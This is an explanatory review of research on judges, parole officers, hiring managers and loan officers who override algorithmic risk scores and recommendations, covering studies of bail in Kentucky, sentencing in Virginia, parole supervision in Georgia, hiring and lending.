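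Scoring decisions this way could change how we rate both judges and tools. A tool that accurately identifies people who will offend with or without bail would do well in the city and Dane County comparisons, even though setting bail for those people would prevent no crime. A judge who predicts less accurately but notices which defendants would respond to bail or drug treatment could do more good.

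## What changed when courts and parole offices adopted risk scores

Officials often adopt risk scores to reduce jail populations. They pair the scores with recommendations to release low-risk defendants but usually leave the final decision to a judge, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of New York bail decisions, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, letting an algorithm decide every case could reduce the number of people jailed by up to 42 per cent with no increase in crime. In Kentucky, Virginia and Georgia, however, judges and parole officers still made the final decisions.

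### Kentucky's bail reform

From June 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a defendant's risk level and advised them not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines what changed, using data on more than a million criminal cases.

In the first months, the share of people in Kentucky released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The share released at all rose only slightly, probably in part because many of these people would otherwise have paid bail and gone home. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. By the start of 2016, judges had gradually returned to their old habits, and more than half of the 13-point rise had disappeared. Kentucky had replaced its twelve-question table in mid-2013, which may have contributed to the reversal.

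To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the pretrial officer a reason over the phone, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). The legislature was also asking judges to be much more lenient. About 90 per cent of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation, but judges had been waiving money bail in only 32 per cent. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, but it did so for scores below 14. Many overrides may therefore have reflected disagreement about how lenient to be, even where the judge accepted the tool's assessment of who was risky.

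A separate Kentucky programme released low-level arrestees automatically, without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43 per cent and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points, with no clear effect on rearrests. The programme covered less serious cases than the 2011 reform, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a rule can change detention much more when nobody has to approve each release.

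### Does a recommendation protect the judge?

Kentucky's reform also let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. Before June 2011, pretrial officers could already tell judges a defendant's risk level, and the scoring stayed the same until mid-2013. High-risk cases never came with a recommendation, so they indicate what would have happened in other cases without one. Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions, excluding offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests.

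The share of low- and moderate-risk cases without money bail rose from 31 to 46 per cent. Judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the state advised against it.

Some of the increase may have come from the scores themselves, because the law also made judges consider them. To allow for this, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk cut-off of 14. After the reform, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the reform, partly because of the "high risk" label and partly because more of the defendants above the cut-off had felony records. The recommendation therefore added at most 6.2 points.

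Low-risk and moderate-risk defendants got the same recommendation, so only the label changes at the boundary between them. Albright compares the label's effect there before and after the reform, and estimates that judges had already used risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. If the label explained the whole earlier gap of 6.5 points, its full effect would be about 8 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8), and compulsory use would have added a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. That would leave 4.6 of the 6.2 points for the recommendation. On a base of 16 per cent, an increase of 4.6 to 6.2 points roughly matches Albright's estimate that recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. The estimate is imprecise, because she had less than three months of data from before the reform.

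Albright argues that a recommendation changes decisions by making mistakes less costly to the judge. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost of blame.

In the model, the judge weighs the chance that the defendant stays in jail if she sets bail against the chance that he misses court or is rearrested if she does not. The model assumes that nobody blames her for misconduct if she has set bail. Suppose the chance of detention is 50 per cent and she gives detention a weight of 10, so the expected harm of setting bail is 5. If the chance of misconduct is 20 per cent and she gives blame a weight of 40, the expected blame for releasing him is 8, which is higher, so she sets bail. A recommendation to release lets her share the blame with the legislature. If that halves the weight of blame, the expected blame falls to 4 and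 she releases him, although she thinks he is as risky as before.

Lenient decisions rose at every score from 0 to 13, even though judges already knew the risk level. Albright reasons that the recommendations should have had no effect if they only provided information about risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and judges hardly needed a tool to see that these people were low-risk.

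These results show that the recommendation affected judges' decisions, but not that it did so by reducing blame. A judge who had taken "moderate" to mean dangerous might have learned from the recommendation that the state considered such people safe enough to release. Others may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it. If judges mainly wanted protection from blame, it is also hard to explain why they later returned to their old habits, unless they found that the recommendation offered little protection.

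A better test would check whether recommendations have more influence when judges have more to fear. Albright offers only indirect evidence on this. She notes that the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study became harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime, perhaps because such arrests expose lenient judges to more public scrutiny. She also cites a Milwaukee case in which a prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

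A judge who seeks protection by following recommendations may follow wrong ones as readily as right ones. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that guidelines recommended. The mistaken recommendations still influenced sentences, so judges did not fully correct for the errors.

Judges also differed in how closely they followed Kentucky's recommendations. In another version of the paper, Albright finds that the lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, even though judges received the same recommendation for both.

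### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added two risk tools to its sentencing guidelines. One recommended alternatives to jail or prison for low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies, and the other allowed longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) finds that judges changed their sentencing in response, but that the tools did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

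The researchers tested whether judges used the scores by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off, who were similar except for the recommendation. According to Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 version, nonviolent offenders who barely qualified as low-risk were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, and *Judging Risk* reports that use varied widely between judges.

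Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing the change in outcomes for eligible offenders with the change for offenders the reform did not cover. Sentences rose for people with high scores and fell for people with low ones, leaving the incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders about the same. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports an estimated rise of 0.8 percentage points in new felony convictions within three years, from a base of 19 per cent, which could easily be chance. Reoffending should have fallen if the changes in sentencing had put more of the likely reoffenders in prison.

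Part of the explanation may be that these offenders were hard to rank. The tool's AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss. A machine-learning model that the researchers built with much more information reached only 0.591. Even perfect compliance with predictions this weak could not have improved safety much.

The sex-offender tool could only authorise longer sentences, but sentences and incarceration rates for sex offenders fell overall after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, much as Albright argues for Kentucky, but they did not test this explanation directly.

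### When mercy counts as an override

Virginia judges' departures from the nonviolent tool varied with defendants' age, sex and race. Among people with the same risk score and guideline sentence, those under 23 got sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older people, women got sentences about 12 per cent shorter than men, and Black defendants got sentences about 13 per cent longer than others. These comparisons are between defendants before the same judge and adjust for a second risk estimate that took race into account, so a higher predicted risk of reoffending does not explain the racial gap.

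Youth raised the risk score because young people reoffend more often. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who knows that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still spares him prison is weighing an aim that the score leaves out, not making an error of prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. Researchers who evaluate sentencing judges only on reoffending will therefore mistake some of their mercy for poor judgment.

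But another judge might spare the same man because she wrongly thinks young people are less dangerous. The two decisions look identical in court records. To tell them apart, researchers could ask judges to write down how likely they think each defendant is to reoffend. They could also compare judges with the tool separately within each age group. Leniency towards all young defendants would not affect how well a judge chose among them, so if she did worse than the tool within that group, it would suggest that she predicted badly or had some other aim.

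A departure can also reflect an illegitimate aim. Longer sentences for Black defendants are as systematic as shorter ones for young defendants, but courts accept youth as a reason for leniency and not race as a reason for severity. Someone has to decide which aims are permitted before anyone can count mistaken overrides. If Virginia wanted judges to be lenient toward the young, it could have built that into the recommendations, which would have made the remaining departures easier to interpret.

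Because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, judges who are reluctant to imprison young people limit how much crime a risk tool can prevent. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may therefore have overestimated both judges' prediction errors and the benefits of algorithms. They expect judges to be similarly reluctant to detain young defendants at bail hearings. That reluctance is harder to defend as a separate aim where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, as it does in the city Angelova and colleagues studied.

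Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young defendants would have fared much worse. In the 2019 version of the paper, the tool raised their chance of incarceration relative to older defendants by 4 percentage points, and full compliance would have raised it by 15. By using their discretion, judges prevented most of the harm to young defendants but gave up much of the expected fall in incarceration.

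That fall depends on what full compliance means. Virginia's tool recommended an alternative punishment without specifying every sentence, so the researchers had to assume the rest. In the appendix, incarceration falls by about 19 percentage points if every low-risk offender avoids custody. It rises by about 5 points if low-risk offenders facing prison get a year in jail and the others get the sentences judges actually gave them. The simulated effect on reoffending is also uncertain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a slight increase, but they assume that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Selective labels make that assumption impossible to check.

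### Parole supervision in Georgia

Parole officers who override a risk tool are usually deciding how closely to supervise someone who has already been released. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a working paper dated October 2023, covers people released on parole in Georgia from 2013 to 2015. Assamidanov is an economist at Claremont Graduate University, and Powell works for the state agency whose officers they studied.

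Georgia's tool gave parolees a score from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 or 10. Among the 8,352 people studied, all with scores next to a cut-off, officers overrode the recommendation in 26 per cent of cases. One table in the paper lists 1,254 stricter overrides and 941 more lenient ones. Another table swaps these two figures, and the paper's reported averages fit the swapped figures better.

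After adjusting for recorded differences, the researchers found that people whom officers supervised more strictly than recommended were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be rearrested within three years. More lenient supervision made no significant difference. If the overrides caused these results, officers reduced crime when they were stricter and saved staff time with little increase in crime when they were more lenient.

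The officers did not choose these people at random. Assamidanov and Powell say that parolees were randomly assigned to officers, but each officer still decided whom to override, and the analysis compares overridden parolees with the rest. The researchers argue that officers picked riskier people for strict supervision, which would make its true benefit even larger. Their figures are mixed. People under stricter supervision had more violent convictions on average than those for whom officers followed the tool (0.49 against 0.29), but they had fewer past drug arrests (1.26 against 1.89) and felony arrests (5.08 against 5.61), and were slightly older. Officers may have been worried about violence and picked people who were less likely to be arrested overall.

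Even if stricter supervision did prevent crime, that would not show that officers had spotted the tool's errors, because closer supervision might have helped anyone near the cut-off. To test the officers' judgment, researchers would need to know whether supervision helped the people they chose more than it would have helped others with the same scores. If parolees were randomly assigned to officers, researchers could at least compare the parolees of officers who often override the tool with those of officers who rarely do.

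### How large the effects are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They rely partly on the Dane County trial, in which the advice did not significantly reduce judges' errors, and on the Virginia study. They also cite Viljoen and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found lower incarceration and slightly less reoffending after courts introduced tools. The odds ratio for incarceration was 0.63, which would reduce a rate of 50 per cent to about 39 per cent. That is a sizeable drop, but Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

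Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature exhaustively for their review, and they warn that their choice of studies may have affected their conclusions. Nearly all the evidence is American, and the best studies cover only a few tools, most of them simple points tables. A small average effect can also hide larger shifts between groups, as in Virginia, where the incarceration rate stayed level while sentences rose for some people and fell for others.

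The review cites neither Stevenson's nor Albright's study of Kentucky. If it had included them, "modest" would poorly describe the effect on bail decisions, since lenient decisions initially rose by about half among cases with a recommendation. The word would fit the effect on release much better, because few additional defendants got out of jail and the change did not last.

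## Hiring managers who overrule tests and screening software

Employers see even fewer of their reviewers' mistakes than courts do. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and the court could record how all of them behaved. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) analysed the records of a large American company that received 88,666 applications for professional jobs between January 2016 and April 2019. The company interviewed 5.4 per cent of the applicants and could see the job performance of only the 0.6 per cent it hired.

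The outcomes that employers do see are also hard to interpret. Courts record missed hearings and lenders record missed payments, but a good hire may mean someone who stays, works fast or gets on with colleagues. Some studies count a screener's choice as good if the applicant later passes the company's interviews. But if screeners and interviewers share a prejudice, a screener who acts on it will seem to choose well.

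### Managers who overrule a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied overrides at 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The exact job is confidential, but it resembles data entry, marking standardised tests or answering calls. The firms paid for training that could take several weeks, but the median worker left after 99 days, so the researchers measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed.

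The firms adopted an online test with questions about technical skills, personality, reasoning and situations that might arise at work. An algorithm used the answers to rate 48 per cent of applicants green (high potential), 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. The firms encouraged managers to use these ratings but still let them hire whomever they preferred.

Each firm introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare sites that had just adopted it with sites that had not. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made testing appear to shorten tenure. Completed jobs lasted 252 days on average before testing and 116 days after it, mainly because later recruits had less time to build up long tenures before the data ended. After adjusting for this, Hoffman and colleagues estimated in a 2017 revision of the paper that testing lengthened tenure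 by just over 25 per cent.

That figure includes an estimate of how long people still in their jobs would stay. When only jobs that had ended are counted, the gain was about 14 per cent, close to the 15 per cent reported in NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, which summarises the paper's first version.

Testing probably helped because the colours predicted how long people would stay and managers took some notice of them. Among people who had left, workers rated green had stayed 122 days on average, those rated yellow 110 and those rated red 92. In a typical group of applicants, managers hired 23 per cent of the greens, 18 per cent of the yellows and 8 per cent of the reds. These results show that the test helped managers, but they do not show that managers chose better than the test would have alone.

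The researchers had to infer overrides because they could see who applied and who started work, but not who received an offer. They grouped the applicants one manager was considering for one site in one month, about 260 people per group on average. They counted an exception each time the manager hired someone with a lower colour rating while someone with a higher rating went unhired, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that group.

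Suppose a manager has ten green applicants, ten yellow ones and five vacancies. She hires four greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of six greens, which counts as six exceptions. The maximum would have been 5 × 10 = 50, if she had hired five yellows. Her exception rate is 6 ÷ 50, or 12 per cent. The average in the data was 22 per cent.

Managers who made more exceptions hired worse people, which suggests that they did not make exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant. Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, new hires stayed about 6 per cent less time when the manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) higher. Sites with more exceptions also gained less from the test. Testing lengthened tenure by just over 25 per cent at a site with an average exception rate, but by only about 10 per cent at a site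 one standard deviation above the average.

Among bail judges, by contrast, Angelova and colleagues found no link between how often a judge overrode the tool and how well the judge performed. The difference may be that some judges learned useful facts from the pretrial officer's notes, while an interview for a routine job adds little to a test.

The comparison between managers does not show that a manager who never overruled the test would do best. A firm might benefit from restraining the managers who overrule the test most often, but do worse if it also restrained a few who choose well. Hoffman and colleagues also did not compare the managers' hires with those the firm would have made using the test alone.

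### Other explanations for the worse hires

Some of the exceptions may not have been overrides. A yellow applicant might get the job because every green applicant turned it down or could not work the required hours. This would distort the result if it happened to some managers more often than to colleagues at the same site, and if the people those managers hired also left sooner. Averaging over many months of hiring reduces the risk. The result also held in groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where a manager was less likely to run out of green applicants.

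A manager might also make exceptions because her green applicants are unusually weak. To test this, the researchers compared people whom a manager had passed over but who started work in a later month with the lower-rated people hired before them.

| People compared | Extra tenure of those passed over, first version | Extra tenure of those passed over, 2017 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Greens passed over for yellows | 8% | 4% |
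| Greens passed over for reds | 24% | 14% |
| Yellows passed over for reds | 17% | 12% |

If managers had been right to make exceptions, the people they chose first should have stayed longer than those passed over and hired later. They did not, although the 4 per cent difference between greens and yellows could be due to chance. The comparison may also make the people passed over look better than they were as a group, because it includes only those who eventually got a job. They were probably better than those who never did, since somebody chose them on a second look.

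Tenure may not have been the managers' aim. A manager might reasonably hire someone likely to leave early if that person would work faster in the meantime. But managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, based on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, from six of the firms. The estimate was 0.11 fewer units an hour, against an average of 8.4, and could easily be chance. Output per hour doesn't measure quality or punctuality, so managers might still have been good at judging those.

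Team needs are an unlikely explanation in these firms, because each employee worked alone on a single task. That also makes the study a poor guide to jobs where colleagues depend on one another. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' private information may be more useful in skilled work. They also note that the managers in their data generally did not supervise the people they hired, which limited the managers' chances to learn from mistakes.

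### Screening CVs for skilled jobs

People who screen CVs have little time to use private information. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) used a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers to test what such screeners miss. The paper is an unfinished draft with missing tables, so its figures are provisional.

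The company trained an algorithm on four years of past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. It then scored about 40,000 new applicants and picked out about 800 with at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 got an interview automatically, and human screeners decided as usual whether to interview the rest. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

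The screeners chose about half of their group for interview. In the other group, about 80 per cent had an interview and the rest withdrew. With 400 people in each group, that is about 120 extra interviews, all with people the screeners would have rejected. Cowgill estimates that 37 per cent of these people passed, which would produce about 44 extra job offers. They were about 14 per cent more likely to pass than candidates both the algorithm and the screeners favoured, and those who joined the company also wrote more code.

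The experiment is strong evidence that screeners turned away good candidates. It provides less evidence about the candidates whom screeners liked and the algorithm did not, because the draft has a blank where it should compare their success rate.

Cowgill also examined how screeners respond to the algorithm's advice. Screeners who judged independently agreed with 60 per cent of its choices, leaving out candidates who had withdrawn, while those who knew its choice agreed with 85 per cent. Knowing the choice therefore cut disagreement from 40 to 15 per cent, a much larger effect than in Dane County, where seeing the tool's recommendation reduced the judge's disagreement by less than a fifth. The screeners may have agreed more readily because their answers did not affect who got an interview, whereas the Dane County judge was deciding whether to impose bail. It is also unclear who these screeners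 were, because Cowgill writes elsewhere in the draft that the company hid the algorithm's role from its recruiting staff.

The screeners then rated the candidates from 1 to 5. On their own, the ratings helped predict who would pass the interviews, but they added nothing once Cowgill took the algorithm's score into account. If the screeners had been allowed to use these ratings to cancel interviews, they would have done little better than cancelling at random among candidates with the same score. The ratings do not show whether the screeners could have found good candidates among the roughly 39,000 whom the algorithm did not pick.

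Li and colleagues used only past records to compare recruiters with algorithms. The recruiters chose whom to interview for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at one company. The researchers built a model that predicted which applicants the company would hire if it interviewed them, and had it choose as many people as the recruiters had. The company hired 10 per cent of the people its recruiters chose to interview. Li and colleagues estimate that it would have hired 32 per cent of the model's choices.

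Li and colleagues had no outcomes for applicants who were not interviewed, so they assume that these applicants would have done as well as interviewed applicants with similar records. That is more plausible here than in a bail court, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that was not in the data. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which let the researchers test the assumption. If recruiters could spot promising people in ways the records did not capture, strict recruiters, who chose only their favourites for interviews, should have had more success than lenient ones, but they did not.

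For applicants who were interviewed, the researchers could compare success rates without filling in missing outcomes. They built a second model to imitate the recruiters' choices, then selected the half of these applicants that each model ranked highest. The company had hired 17 per cent of those selected only by the predictive model, and 7 per cent of those selected only by the model imitating the recruiters.

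The predictive model had a serious drawback, because Black and Hispanic applicants made up only 4.2 per cent of its choices, compared with 9.4 per cent of the people the recruiters interviewed. A recruiter who overrode the model to interview more of these applicants might have lowered the success rate, but she could have had a legitimate aim that the success rate doesn't measure.

Li and colleagues found that a different algorithm could avoid much of this conflict. It gave extra credit to applicants whose predictions were uncertain. If two applicants each have an estimated 20 per cent chance of being hired, but the margin of error is 5 points for one and 15 for the other, it scores them at 25 and 35 and selects the second for an interview. The company then learns more about kinds of people it has rarely interviewed. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3 per cent of this algorithm's choices,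 and its estimated success rate was 27 per cent, far above the recruiters' 10 per cent. Changing the algorithm may therefore help these applicants more than relying on recruiters to correct it.

Both studies' main results rely on the company's own interviewers to judge quality. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on AI assessment of recorded interviews, instead tracks applicants' later success in the labour market. The AI's assessments predicted that success substantially better than human recruiters' did. Following applicants into other jobs provides some of the missing outcomes, although other employers' prejudices also affect who succeeds. The comparison doesn't show whether recruiters who saw the AI's assessment would know when to reject it.

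### When the recommendation is biased

Employers often rely on human review to stop an algorithm from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but not nationality bias.

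The Commission has described the result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that participants largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one. These can both be true, because participants may have given the same small weight to advice from either system. The experiment is therefore better evidence that professionals failed to tell the two systems apart than that they trusted AI too much.

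A reviewer who sees one case at a time has difficulty telling biased recommendations from fair ones. Suppose an algorithm chooses a man over an equally qualified woman. The choice is defensible by itself, and the bias shows only when the algorithm chooses the man in 45 of 50 such pairs. A reviewer who sees five pairs has little chance of noticing. Someone who checks all of the algorithm's recommendations together could find the pattern much more easily.

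*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people assessed candidates for 16 high-status and low-status occupations. Participants worked with simulated AI models that the researchers had programmed to favour candidates by race. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) gives the finding that most employers will have heard.

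Wilson and colleagues describe their participants as people, not recruiters, and the 90 per cent figure may hide large differences between conditions. It also means little without knowing how often participants would have chosen the same candidates without advice. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's study, in which professionals largely ignored the advice they received. Those professionals may have had more confidence in their own judgment, or their tasks may have made the advice easier to resist.

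Wilson and colleagues also wanted to know whether knowledge of AI, personal biases and anti-discrimination interventions affect such decisions. An intervention that makes people examine their own prejudices could help those who share the algorithm's bias, but it would be less useful to unprejudiced people who assume the algorithm has a good reason for its choice.

Algorithmic advice can also make human assessments fairer. In a field experiment by Avery and co-authors, evaluators rated female applicants lower than male ones when they did not see AI scores, and showing the scores closed the gap. The researchers calculate that using the AI would produce less gender diversity than hiring without it only if the AI were substantially biased against women.

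## Loan officers who adjust a credit model's output

Lenders can judge their decisions more easily than employers can because they know how much each borrower repaid, though they can't see how much rejected applicants would have repaid. Loan officers also have more ways to depart from an algorithm's recommendation than bail judges do. An officer who follows a recommendation to approve a loan may still lend more than recommended, charge a lower rate or give the borrower longer to repay.

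The usual argument for keeping loan officers is that they can use soft information, meaning facts that are hard to record as numbers, such as whether a shop owner seems honest or has relatives who would help her repay. *Models behaving badly*, a paper in the Review of Finance, contrasts this with hard information, such as credit scores and bank statements. The usual objection is that officers may put their own interests ahead of the lender's, which economists call an agency problem. For example, an officer who earns a bonus for every loan may approve borrowers she expects to default.

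### People against full automation

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) describe a randomised experiment on car loan underwriting, the work of assessing an application and setting the loan's terms. Algorithmic underwriting produced profits 10.2 per cent higher than human underwriting and default rates 6.8 per cent lower.

Human underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters did much worse, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable. In a 2020 draft, Jansen and colleagues had considered the possibility that experienced underwriters would keep an advantage with low-income borrowers who had short credit histories, because people can review more nuanced information.

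Underwriters' interests seem to explain part of the gap, which was larger at the underwriting thresholds where agency conflicts were most likely. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), human underwriters had an incentive to charge too little to win loans from competing lenders. Chen and colleagues also summarise a 2022 study by Miao Liu of a small-business lender in China, where a machine-learning model did better than loan officers. The officers used fewer of the recorded facts, combined them in simpler ways and gave more weight to striking ones.

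These results show that an algorithm can make better lending decisions than a person, but not how well people override an algorithm. Jansen and colleagues compared human underwriting with full automation, so no underwriter in the comparison could override the algorithm's decision.

### A slider for half of the lenders

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model. The lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. They subscribed to Credit2B, whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 on the likelihood of paying on time and recommended a credit limit.

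On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of 428 lenders a slider to raise or lower the recommended credit limit, and told them to use it to add their expertise and private information. The other lenders still saw only the recommendation. Many lenders could already depart from it, sometimes with a manager's approval, and the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by 62 per cent on average. The trial therefore tested the effect of giving lenders more discretion, rather than the effect of having people review the model at all.

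Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred them from the amounts lent. Departures from the model grew by 18 per cent more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. The lenders with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, which moved credit from the safest customers towards those with lower scores.

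On average the slider seems to have helped. Customers' payment behaviour and later credit scores improved more in the portfolios of lenders who had it. But the reduction in credit risk came only from private firms that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. Costello and colleagues suggest that, for other firms, the model could already draw on online information that lenders once had to gather themselves.

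Where several suppliers competed for a customer, credit risk got worse with the slider, but sales orders grew. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time. A supplier might sensibly accept a greater risk of late payment to win a valuable customer, so repayment alone is not a fair test of these overrides.

It is less clear that lenders were using private information. Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, points out that the extra departures were concentrated among newer customers, whom lenders had had little time to learn about. The departures also seemed larger for public companies than for private ones, although a supplier should have more to add about private companies. Sutherland considers salience as an alternative explanation. A new control on the screen may have drawn lenders' attention to credit limits they would otherwise have left alone.

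If so, the improvement may still be real, but it would be evidence that prompting lenders to think again helps, not that their knowledge does. The data also ended in February 2019, three months after the slider appeared, which is too soon to show how the new mix of customers would fare in a recession. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Showing officers the algorithm's reasons

In another field experiment, loan officers improved on a highly accurate algorithm. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had people and the algorithm assess loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. Joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone, which is complementarity in the strict sense. The size of the gain varied between these four conditions.

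Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with Lu, describes the researchers as encouraging officers to evaluate recommendations critically. Lu explains that they did this by showing officers the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Seeing these factors hardly changed how often officers disagreed with the algorithm, but their overrides became more selective and more often correct.

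Evidence that the algorithm had contradicted itself helped officers most. For example, the algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing factors that mostly count in his favour. An officer can notice such a conflict without being better than the algorithm at predicting default. Officers whose way of judging applicants differed from the algorithm's disagreed with it more often, but this did not improve the joint decisions.

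Most of the gain came from a small number of corrections, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. This fits Schoeffer and colleagues' proof that a reviewer who overrides an algorithm more than twice as often as it errs must lower accuracy. When the algorithm is highly accurate, an officer reaches that limit after very few overrides.

Lu says that officers who saw the rationale rejected fewer good borrowers, without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu does not explain in the interview how the researchers counted wrongful rejections, which lenders normally cannot observe.

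*1 + 1 > 2?*, a related paper by Lu and Zhang, reports that loan officers need both the machine's explanations and a lot of information about applicants to check them against. In its field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, officers' decisions improved significantly when they had both. The combination also reduced gender bias, whereas professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. The two loan papers share two authors and have very similar designs, so they may not be independent evidence.

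### Reversing rejections in Zhejiang

At a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to review the model's recommendations. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 per cent, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. It also wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses, and it expected soft information to matter more for them.

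The model uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the customer officer who prepared the application. The loan officer makes the final decision and records the reasons.

Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. A credit model had recommended rejecting 61 per cent of them. The officers also set more generous terms than the model did, with an average credit limit of about 162,000 yuan rather than 127,000, a repayment period of 25 months rather than 17, and an interest rate of 14.5 per cent rather than 18.2.

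The researchers estimate that the average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officer's terms and would have earned 12,109 yuan on the model's. Averaged over all the loans, the officers' changes added profit equal to 0.2 per cent of the sum lent, but they reduced the estimated profit on about 43 per cent of loans.

Even that gain depends on the researchers' estimate of what the company would have earned on the model's terms, which nobody could observe. In one example, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 per cent. The officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 per cent, the borrower drew 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid on the same schedule, and that the company would have made 3,491 yuan at the higher rate. They credit the officer with the difference of 2,442 yuan.

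But the model's terms earned more for each yuan lent, at 7.0 per cent against 5.9. If the company had lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar borrower on the same terms, it would have made 6,982 yuan in total, about 1,050 more than under the officer's decision. Whether the officer added value therefore depends on whether the company had money to spare. This matters beyond the one example because differences in the amount lent explain most of the variation in officers' estimated contributions.

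In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a discussion of the paper, Miao Liu also objects that the calculation assumes a borrower would have been equally likely to default on the model's terms. Suppose the model would have lent a shopkeeper 100,000 yuan, which he could have repaid, but an officer lent him 200,000 and he defaulted. The researchers assume that he would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, so they attribute to the model part of a loss that the officer caused. Liu notes that an officer's discretion does the most harm in these cases.

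The assumption is hardest to defend for the 61 per cent of loans that the model would have refused, because the alternative was to lend the money to someone else. Chen and colleagues allow for this by using the average interest rate on other recent loans, but they keep the actual borrower's repayment record, so their comparison cannot show whether officers were wise to reverse the rejections. Once they accounted for the changes officers made to the amount, rate and length of loans, reversing a rejection made no clear difference to estimated profit.

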